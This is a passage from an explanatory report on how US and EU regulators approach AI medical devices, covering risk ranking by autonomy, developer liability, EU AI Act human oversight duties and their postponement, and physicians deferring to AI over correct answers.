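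The agency is also considering how to regulate generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a paper, published in August, that would rank a device's risk by how far it goes from informing people towards acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A strongly worded recommendation would count as riskier than a bare risk score. This distinction is sensible because it treats persuasion as a risk even when the doctor formally makes the decision. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to this approach.

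Responsibility for mistakes is also in dispute. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate them.

The European Union goes further by making human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

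The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Doctors who are free to disregard an AI may still fail to do so when they should. The physicians in Chanda's study had that freedom, and some still gave up correct answers.
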